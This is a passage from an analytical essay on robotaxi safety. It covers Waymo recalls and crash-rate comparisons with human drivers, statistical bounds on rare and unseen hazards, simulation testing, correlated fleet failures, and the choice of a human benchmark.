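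Citations per stopped school bus would be a better measure than citations per mile. If Waymo's cars met a stopped bus every 1,000 miles, they met 18,000 in the nine weeks, and police cited them at 1 in 1,500 of those buses. If they met one every 100,000 miles, they met 180, and police cited them at 1 in 15. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those rates.

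### What the low injury count can show

Parks counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to at least eight. The table covers the failures described above, except the Cruise case.

| Situation | Does a typical driver meet it every year? | Failures on record | Encounters on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead traffic signals in San Francisco | Yes | Unknown number of stalled cars | More than 7,000 |
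| Flooded higher-speed road | Probably not | One in the filing, others reported in May | None |
| Closed freeway lane | Yes | At least 24 | None |
| Police traffic break | Probably not | 1 | None |
| Police directing traffic by hand | Probably | At least 1 | None |
| Stopped school bus | Yes | At least 27 in Austin and Atlanta | None |

Most of these failures happened in situations that people know well. They are evidence that robotaxis have odd weaknesses on ordinary roads, and they lower r by some amount. They provide much less evidence about k, because only the flooded road and the traffic break are clearly unusual for people, and there is no count of encounters with either.

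The reports of these failures mention no injuries. The investigations do include one, in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Children near a school are a familiar hazard, so that injury counts against r if the machine could have avoided it.

A record with so few injuries rules out the highest levels of risk. If each of the 24 entries into closed lanes had carried a 20% chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries would have been about 0.5%. At a 5% chance per entry, it would have been 29%, so the record is quite consistent with a 5% risk of injury each time a car enters a construction zone, which would be alarming.

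Even that calculation wrongly treats the 24 entries as independent trials. Seven happened on one day in the Bay Area and five on one day in Phoenix. If several cars drove through the same gap in the cones into a stretch where nobody happened to be working, their safe passage is closer to one piece of evidence than to five or seven.

Other people may also have prevented some of the harm. Drivers in San Francisco swerved around stalled cars, and a police officer blocked the robotaxi on Interstate 280. The outcomes therefore partly depended on people adapting, which would be harder to rely on with more robotaxis and fewer human drivers. The car in the flood also happened to be empty, and the same software error could have killed a passenger.

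The count of failures is probably also too low, since it depends on cameras, witnesses and police. California only recently allowed police to cite a company for its cars' traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). An increase in citations there could mean that the cars are driving worse or that police have begun to write tickets.

Finally, the most severe outcomes are so rare that a short record may not include any. If harms are weighted by severity, one death in a construction zone could outweigh all the harm recorded from closed lanes so far. Waymo could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how many closures, flooded lanes and stopped buses its cars have encountered, as it did for dark traffic signals.

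## Estimating the risk from situations a machine has not yet met

Even if Waymo published every encounter its cars have had with floods and closed lanes, the record would leave out situations the cars have not met yet. Some of those will cause harm, so the total risk has to include an estimate for them too.

### How rare events add up

Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a sample of tickets. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would almost certainly not find a grand-prize winner, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes are also very rare per mile, and so are many of the unusual events that could cause one. Engineers say such events have a heavy tail when there are so many rare kinds that together they happen fairly often.

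Suppose there are a million kinds of unusual event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles. An engineer could reasonably ignore any one kind, but together they occur about once every 10,000 miles (10 billion divided by a million), which is roughly a year's driving for many Americans.

Engineers could learn much more easily from 100 kinds of event, each met once in a million miles, than from a million kinds, each met once in 10 billion miles. In both cases, the combined rate is one event per 10,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have met about 27,000 events in their 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. With 100 kinds, they would have met each kind about 270 times, and engineers could have trained the software on every kind. With a million kinds, nearly every event would have been the first of its kind, and training on all the events would have covered less than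 3% of the kinds.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones before launch may cost too much. A car could handle every known hazard well and still carry a large risk from those not yet found.

The example probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because a machine doesn't need separate training for every kind of event. Braking works whether the object in the road is a mattress or a sofa. Waymo's record also puts an upper limit on our estimate of how dangerous rare events are on the roads where it drives. Its safety figures imply three crashes with serious injury or worse over those 271.3 million miles. If its cars met 27,000 rare events, at most three of those events ended in such a crash.

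That is reassuring about typical rare events, but less so about the worst ones. An article in Nautilus explains why with a made-up series of numbers. Most are small, but about one in a thousand is near a million, so after a million draws the average seems to have settled at around 1,000. Then a single draw of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000. The average harm per event could jump in the same way if one very rare kind of event killed many people.

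### Estimating how much is still unseen

A fleet's log of unusual events contains a clue to what is missing from it. If nearly every event belongs to a kind that has come up many times, new kinds are probably rare. If many kinds have come up only once, there are probably many others that have not come up at all. The Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

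chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events logged

If a log has 10,000 events and 800 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 800/10,000, or 8%. This works because each of those 800 events is of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. So 8% of the logged events were new compared with all the others, and the next event should be new about as often.

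*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this reasoning to kinds of event that a machine-learning system has met too few times to handle reliably. Suppose 300 kinds in the log came up exactly twice. The chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen only once before is then about 2 × 300/10,000, or 6%. Adding the 8% chance of a kind never seen before, a developer who wanted at least two examples of every kind would have too few for about 14% of events.

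The result can be used directly in the comparison with human drivers. In the earlier example, the machine met 20 unfamiliar events per million miles and could crash in 3.24 of them before it matched the human total. If 8% of those events were of new kinds, it would meet 1.6 of them per million miles. It could crash in every one of these and still do no worse than people if it crashed in fewer than about 9% of the other unfamiliar events. But at 20 unfamiliar events per million miles, a fleet would need to drive 500 million miles to log 10,000 of them.

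The rule assumes that each event is an independent draw from the same mix, but a single power cut can break that assumption. Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 events were dark traffic signals from one power cut, like the one in San Francisco. We can learn very little from them about other days. Without them, the log has 3,000 events and still has 800 kinds seen once, so the chance that an event on an ordinary day is of a new kind is about 27% instead of 8%.

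The answer also depends on how finely the events are sorted. Many more events will be new if every object in the road counts as its own kind than if all of them count as one. A sensible compromise is to separate events only when they call for different driving. The log also has to include events that the machine did not recognise as unusual, so people or other software must search the recordings for them.

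A new city or season changes the mix of unusual events. Waymo says that none of the cities in its safety data has appreciable snowfall. Suppose it opens in a snowy city, where half of the unusual events in winter involve snow or ice and the other half come from the old mix. All of the snow and ice events are new to the fleet, and so are 8% of the others, which raises the chance that an unusual event is of a new kind from 8% to 54%. An engineer could not have calculated this from the old log, because it contains no data on how much snow changes the mix. The operator would need to start a separate log for the new conditions and treat the early estimates with caution.

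The rule also does not estimate harm, and many new kinds of event may be harmless, such as a parade float parked at the kerb. But operators could publish the two counts used in the rule without revealing anything about their software, and outsiders would learn much more from those counts than from another total of miles driven.

### What clean miles can prove

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, its true death rate could still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. At a rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

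RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09/100 million) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years.

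Robotaxis have since made the smaller figure, 275 million miles, attainable. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles.

The target has also moved a little. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the required distance to 294 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million would fall just short even with no deaths at all. An incident tracker by Humanoid Liability lists one fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo, in January 2025. Waymo's own safety page does not list fatal crashes separately, but they can make up at most three of the crashes it counts, because it counts only three with serious injury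 or worse. (It leaves a crash out of that group until it has the police report.)

The table shows the upper bound for each possible count, treating a fatal crash as one death.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |
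| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million |

Based on one fatal crash, the best single estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.37 per 100 million miles, about a third of the national rate. But the upper bound is 1.75, so on this count alone the machine could still be worse than people. The national rate is also a crude benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways, and the Waymo figure includes any fatal crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

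The 3/n rule also applies to a single kind of event. If Waymo's cars have never met a particular hazard in 271.3 million miles, they probably meet it less than once in 90 million miles on the same roads. At 50 million miles a quarter, they could still meet it about twice a year, and a fleet ten times as large could meet it more than 20 times. The bound applies to each unseen hazard separately, so a very large number of them could still add up to a serious risk. The Good–Turing rule is more useful for assessing that total risk because it estimates the hazards' combined frequency.

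Older miles may not count in full. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. For example, Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars drive past school buses. If only the latest 50 million miles counted, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles even with no deaths. Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so discarding all older miles would be too strict, but an analyst should at least check whether the crash rate changed after each major release.

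### Searching for unmet situations in simulation

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards in road vehicles that arise without any equipment fault, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the goal as shrinking the unknown, hazardous group until the remaining risk is small enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for judging that risk, but it doesn't specify how many such scenarios exist or how often they occur.

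*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that outsiders can run on a self-driving system without seeing its code. The paper is half of a two-part University of Michigan study posted in October 2026. The first test resembles a driving test. It covers skills such as turning left across traffic, each at several levels of difficulty, and the system fails a skill if it has a single collision.

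The second test puts the system into simulated traffic and lets situations develop on their own. The simulated drivers behave like those in real driving data, and at each moment there is a small chance that one will overlook a neighbouring vehicle for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these lapses until the simulated crash rate was close to the real one in Michigan (2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, 3.00 in real traffic).

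Crashes are so rare that a tester would have to simulate enormous distances to see many of them. Importance sampling estimates the ordinary crash rate from far fewer simulated miles. The simulator selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes its dangerous moves more frequent, and then corrects for this in the results. If a dangerous cut-in normally happens once in 100,000 chances and the simulator raises that to once in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

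*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, passed 6 of the 14 skills. The system obeyed the traffic lights every time but collided in 79% of cases where someone crossed the street away from a crosswalk. In the simulated traffic, it had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It did this badly even though the researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of everything around it.

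These results say very little about commercial robotaxis. At Autoware's crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had over 800,000 crashes by now. The study is more useful as evidence that the method finds faults nobody had specified in advance. Liu and colleagues describe three:

- When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.
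- When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes.
- While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

All three happened in situations that most drivers know well. They would count against the routine reduction, r, but they provide almost no evidence about the unfamiliar-harm ratio, k.

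The simulator generates its hazards from a model of human error. Liu and colleagues took the types of error from the NHTSA crash survey behind the 94% figure, so the simulated dangers come from drivers who fail to notice or misjudge something. The simulated streets never flood or lose power, and no police officer directs cars through a junction, so a system could pass both tests perfectly and still drive into a creek. Importance sampling can't help, because it makes rare events more frequent only if the simulator can produce them.

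Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, used recordings of real crashes to generate more than 4,000 simulated crashes and near-crashes. Their simulated drivers brake before impact much as real drivers do, which earlier generators often got wrong. But the scenarios follow the mix of crashes that human drivers have, so they could largely miss a machine's worst situations if people hardly ever crash in them.

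Testers should add floods and dead traffic signals to simulations by hand, since both have already caused trouble, but this doesn't reveal unknown hazards. If there were a million kinds of unusual event, 10,000 handmade scenarios would cover only 1% of them. Simulation can therefore lower the estimate of harm from the situations it includes, while the estimate for everything else still has to come from logs of real driving.

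### When many machines fail at once

The calculations so far mostly treat failures as separate events. In a correlated failure, many machines fail at once because they share software, a support service or a triggering event.

Suppose an operator has a fleet of 4,000 cars, and each car stalls independently on one day in 1,000. About 4 cars stall on an average day, and more than 10 stall on only about one day in 350. Now suppose instead that all 4,000 cars stall together on one day in 1,000 and never stall separately. The average is still 4 stalls a day, so the average number of stalls per car or per mile can't be used to tell the two fleets apart.

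A clean record is also much weaker evidence against a shared failure. The second fleet has a 69% chance of going a year without a stall. If it does, an analyst who applied the 3/n rule to its 1.46 million car-days would conclude that each car stalls less than once in about 487,000 days. But a shared trigger has only 365 trials in that year, one per day, so it could still occur as often as once in 122 days.

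If every stall does the same harm however many other cars have stalled, the two fleets cause the same harm in the long run, and comparing their averages is enough. The average is misleading when stalled cars make each other's situation worse. In the earlier example, five remote assistants each answer one request a minute. A stalled car in the first fleet usually gets an answer within a minute, so 4,000 stalls over 1,000 days lead to about 67 hours of waiting in total. In the second fleet, the same number of stalls leaves the last car waiting more than 13 hours, and the total is about 26,700 hours, 400 times as much.

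Harm to other people can also grow faster than the number of failures. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page includes a case in Austin in which a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, though the ambulance service said this had no significant effect on patients. A crew can usually get around one stalled car. If hundreds stall across a city, as a smaller number did in the San Francisco power cut, they may block the detour as well. Sometimes harm grows more slowly than the number of failures. For example, a second robotaxi stuck behind the first on a closed street adds little to the delay.

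People also fail together, for example on the first icy morning of winter. When the shared cause is a faulty software update, as in the school-bus failures, an operator can limit the damage by updating a few cars first. If a bad update reached only 200 of the 4,000 cars, the five assistants could clear the queue in 40 minutes. Updating a few cars first wouldn't help in a power cut, and Koopman argues companies should also plan their staffing for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

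An analyst should therefore add a separate term for shared failures, based on how often the trigger occurs, how many cars it would stop and the harm from stopping that many. This term has to be recalculated as the fleet grows. With 8,000 cars and the same five assistants, one shared stall would cause four times as much waiting as with 4,000, or twice as much per mile driven. Values of r and k from a small fleet may therefore be too favourable for a large one, even if the software is just as good.

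## Checking the estimate against measured crash rates

Estimating the harm from rare events takes a lot of guesswork, but a fleet's total crash rate is a strong check on the result. It already includes every unfamiliar event the cars met in service, even the ones nobody recognised as unfamiliar. Dividing the machine's crashes per mile by people's crashes per mile on similar roads therefore measures the whole sum at once. If R is that ratio, then in the earlier notation:

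R = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)k

An R below 1 means that the machine crashed less often than people did, and R can be measured without knowing w, r or k. The result holds only for the operating domain, software and support staff in place when it was measured.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues made the best independent measurement so far, for IIHS. Their main difficulty was that companies report many minor contacts that drivers don't. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Drivers usually have to report only crashes that injure someone or do more than a set amount of damage, and they often don't report even those.

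Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports from all operators, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

For each crash, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

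These judgments are subjective, but they fit the other evidence in the reports. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes".

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, based on about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. R is therefore 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

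Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. National figures cited by Waymo put the 2022 rates at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is higher because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

The results vary by city:

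| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and its own figures for that longer period show 84% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers.

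### Waymo's larger data set

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) covered Waymo's latest figures in late September. The figures include 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, it reports 0.29 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 1.61. Both of Waymo's rates are 82% lower than the human benchmarks.

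The company is measuring itself, but it publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have put the method through peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types. Jang notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and that single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. The newer data show a similar pattern:

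| Type of injury crash | Expected from people over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

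Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. A car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

The single-vehicle figure is also evidence about unfamiliar situations. A machine that often misread unfamiliar roads would probably drive off some of them or hit something, as the robotaxi in the creek did. There were two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles, which suggests that such errors seldom hurt anyone on these streets. But many of the cars were empty, and a car that misread the road and stopped in traffic could be hit from behind, which would put the crash in the front-to-rear row instead.

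### What the total implies about unfamiliar situations

The measured total also limits how badly the machine can have done in unfamiliar situations. The worst case for k is that the machine never crashed in a familiar situation, so that all its harm came from unfamiliar ones. In that case (1 − w)k = R. Any harm in familiar situations leaves less for the unfamiliar ones, so in general:

k ≤ R / (1 − w)

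With R = 0.32 and w = 0.95, k is at most 6.4. With w = 0.60, k is at most 0.8, which would mean the machine did less harm than people even in unfamiliar situations.

This is a problem for sceptics who believe both that unfamiliar situations account for a large part of human harm and that machines do much worse in them. On the roads where Waymo drives, the two beliefs can't both be true, because together they imply far more crashes than Waymo has had. A sceptic who accepts a high w can still believe in a fairly high k, but a high k then matters less.

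The table shows the limit on k for the range of w from the crash survey, with 0.60 for comparison.

| Measure | R | w = 0.60 | w = 0.81 | w = 0.95 | w = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 16 |
| The same, at the top of the confidence interval | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 8 | 20 |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 9 |

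The true k is probably well below these limits, because some of Waymo's crashes began in familiar situations. If the machine avoids 80% of familiar harm and w is 0.95, an R of 0.32 implies a k of 2.6, while the break-even ratio is 16.2. The measured total also sets a minimum for r. To reach an R of 0.32, the machine must have avoided about 66% of familiar harm even if it never crashed in an unfamiliar situation.

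The limit also gives a maximum chance of crashing in an unfamiliar event. The machine in an earlier example met 20 unfamiliar events per million miles and crashed in 20% of them. It had 4.76 crashes per million miles in total, so Waymo's rate of 1.28 rules that machine out on these roads. Waymo's cars crashed in at most 6.4% of unfamiliar events if they met 20 per million miles, or at most 0.64% if they met 200.

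Sorting the 64 crashes by whether they began in familiar or unfamiliar situations would give an estimate instead of only a limit. Over the same 50 million miles, people would have had about 203 crashes, and about 10 of those would have begun in unfamiliar situations if w is 0.95. So the machine did worse than people in unfamiliar situations if more than about 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes began in them, and better if fewer did. Teoh and colleagues did not sort the crashes this way. The crash descriptions are public, although companies redact parts of them, so sorting them would be much quicker than sorting thousands of human crash files.

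#### The assumptions behind the limit

The calculation assumes that Waymo's cars and human drivers met the same mix of events. But Waymo sometimes suspends service in floods, while the human figures include everyone who drove through the storm. If Waymo's cars met half as many unfamiliar events per mile as people did, their chance of crashing in each one, relative to people's, could be twice that implied by the limit on k.

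It also assumes that crash counts measure harm fairly. None of the 64 crashes killed anyone, but 50 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. Crash counts also leave out delayed ambulances and any illegal pass of a school bus that doesn't end in a crash.

Finally, w has to be right for the roads in question. The range of 0.81 to 0.98 comes from a national survey of fairly serious crashes, including those on freeways and country roads. City streets have fewer deer and probably more roadworks, so their w could be higher or lower.

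### Where machine crashes differ in kind

Two studies compared the types of crashes that machines and people have, and they seem to disagree about turns. Jang used a language model to sort the federal crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under several definitions of a reportable crash.

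Single-vehicle crashes met that test, and so did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Their share of driverless crashes was between 23% and 46% of their share of human ones. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. Driverless cars were also stationary unusually often. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of them had stopped before impact, compared with 6% of human-driven ones.

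The result for turns is less secure than the result for single-vehicle crashes. The model's crash types matched the reports' coded fields 74% of the time overall. Its mistakes on single-vehicle crashes made the difference look smaller, but the coded fields can't identify a turn across another vehicle's path. Jang therefore also counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The machines' share was still lower in the unweighted comparisons, but not after Jang adjusted the human crashes to match the places and conditions in which the machines drove.

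Jang also shows that using tows to identify severe crashes can distort such a comparison. Operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't continue by itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. Counting every tow made severe backing crashes seem about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remained.

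The older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), matched each of 548 California crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS) with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at a similar place and time. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the ADS vehicles, and the odds that the vehicle was turning were about twice as high. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light makes the sensors less reliable and that turns require more awareness of the surroundings than the ADS vehicles had.

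The study describes these ratios as a higher probability of an accident, but it compares crashes with other crashes and has no mileage for each condition. Suppose people have 100 crashes on some set of roads, 5 of them at dusk, and machines driving the same miles have 20 crashes, 4 of them at dusk. The odds of a crash being at dusk are 4 to 16 for the machines and 5 to 95 for people, so the odds ratio is 4.75, even though the machines have fewer crashes at dusk than people do.

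The data behind these ratios have other limitations. The ADS crashes come from reports that companies had to file even for trivial damage, while the human crashes come from police records. A robotaxi that brushes a parked car while turning is therefore more likely to be counted than a person who does the same. The data also include crashes in which a person was driving the ADS vehicle. In the full data set, a person was driving in 72% of the crashes in which an ADS vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one. Abdel-Aty and Ding had matched crashes by time of day, so little real difference in daylight should have remained. Some of the difference at dusk could come from how the two sources record the light.

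The two results for turns are also not directly comparable. Jang counted only driverless operation, filtered out trivial contacts and looked at one kind of turning crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding included test vehicles with people at the wheel and counted every crash during a turn. Their finding might be right for the cars of that period. Either way, turning and driving at dusk are familiar situations, so any weakness there reduces r, and the total crash rate already includes the resulting crashes.

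### Objections that change the size of the advantage

#### Empty cars

Injury counts favour Waymo partly because many of its cars were empty. Among crashes of occupied cars, 15 of 33 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of 31 for empty cars. If all 64 crashes had involved occupied cars and the same share had ended this way, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. That would reduce Waymo's advantage on this measure from about 75% to 66%.

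This correction is rough, because trips with a passenger may use different roads from trips to pick one up. But airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

#### Unreported human crashes

People fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes with injuries, according to the national estimates Waymo uses. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, so correcting for it mostly favours the machine. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. Without that adjustment, its advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

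A better objection is that Teoh and colleagues excluded minor contacts from Waymo's count. Before that exclusion, driverless Waymo cars had 372 contacts on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. But the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police, so it isn't comparable with a count of every robotaxi contact, however minor. In Waymo's newer data, 41% of the collisions between vehicles or with objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

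For errors in the filter to reverse the result, about 203 of the 372 contacts would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found. Jang's version of the same test classed 26.8% of comparable incidents from all operators as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, R would rise from 0.32 to about 0.40.

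#### The choice of human benchmark within a city

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo used only the city, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and added unreported crashes. Each of these choices is defensible, but the fivefold gap makes it unclear how much of Waymo's advantage comes from its benchmark.

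A deliberately harsh comparison sets all of Waymo's reported injury crashes, including minor ones, against the lower human rates from Teoh and colleagues, with no correction for unreported crashes. In the four cities that both sources cover, weighted by where Waymo has driven, the human rate is about 1.44 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67. Waymo's rate is still 54% lower, although the human figures are from earlier years.

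#### Crashes that other drivers cause

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. Comparing just those 10 with the human total would be unfair unless that total also excluded crashes that other people caused, since most human drivers are sometimes hit through no fault of their own.

Robotaxis may provoke crashes by braking or stopping unexpectedly. The total includes any such crash in which the Waymo was hit, but not a crash between two other vehicles that swerved around a stopped robotaxi without touching it. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, but with only 13 cases, the data are also consistent with no difference.

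Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because people file them to seek payment from the other party. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo worked with the insurer Swiss Re on that study, so it isn't fully independent.

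#### Help from remote staff

Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely. The measured crash rate reflects the assistants' help, which is right for judging the service as a whole, but k for the software alone could be higher than the limits above.

### Objections that could reverse it

The result might not hold for other operators. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo is the only company in the study that published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but this number can't be compared with the human rate without the distance those cars drove.

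California's regulators collected some mileage for Cruise. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used it to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's rate over about one million driverless miles was below the human benchmark, while Cruise's, over about three-quarters of a million, was significantly above it. The distances are small and the software is old, but the results show that two driverless operators in the same city can have crash rates on opposite sides of the human rate. Waymo's rate is therefore a poor guide to that of a new operator that hasn't published its mileage.

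The choice of service area creates a similar problem. Comparing the machine with people in the same cities is reasonable for the places where it already drives, but not for anywhere else. Both data sets exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes, and both include little or no snow. A machine could have an R of 0.32 on city streets and above 1 on an icy freeway. The evidence from the existing cities is encouraging so far. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its driverless mileage more than quadrupled.

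Extra driving could also cancel the benefit. R compares harm per mile, but a robotaxi drives empty between passengers, and its trips may replace walking or bus rides rather than car trips. If it drives two miles for every mile of human driving it replaces, the harm per replaced mile is 0.64 of the human level. At a little over three miles, the advantage in police-reportable crashes disappears. Teoh and colleagues suggest studying how robotaxi mileage relates to human ride-hailing mileage, which would show how close a service is to that point.

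A shared failure that killed many people at once could also reverse the result, and a low crash rate beforehand would give little warning of it.

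## Choosing the standard and reaching a decision

A measured crash rate shows how a machine compares with one group of human drivers. A regulator still has to decide which drivers the machine must beat and whether beating them is enough.

### Which human driver?

Most published comparisons use the average driver as the standard. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a machine that crashes at the average rate falls somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one in safety. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) raises a similar objection to a claim that Tesla's supervised system, FSD, is about seven times as safe as the average driver, because that average includes many older cars with no safety technology.

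NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* counts 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, of whom 11,367, or 20%, were over the alcohol limit. If they drove a negligible share of all miles, leaving them out lowers the human rate by 20%. Drunk-driving crashes account for 30% of deaths, but using that figure would overstate the reduction, because a sober driver can still be hit by a drunk one. Leaving out speeding drivers as well brings the total reduction to about 32%.

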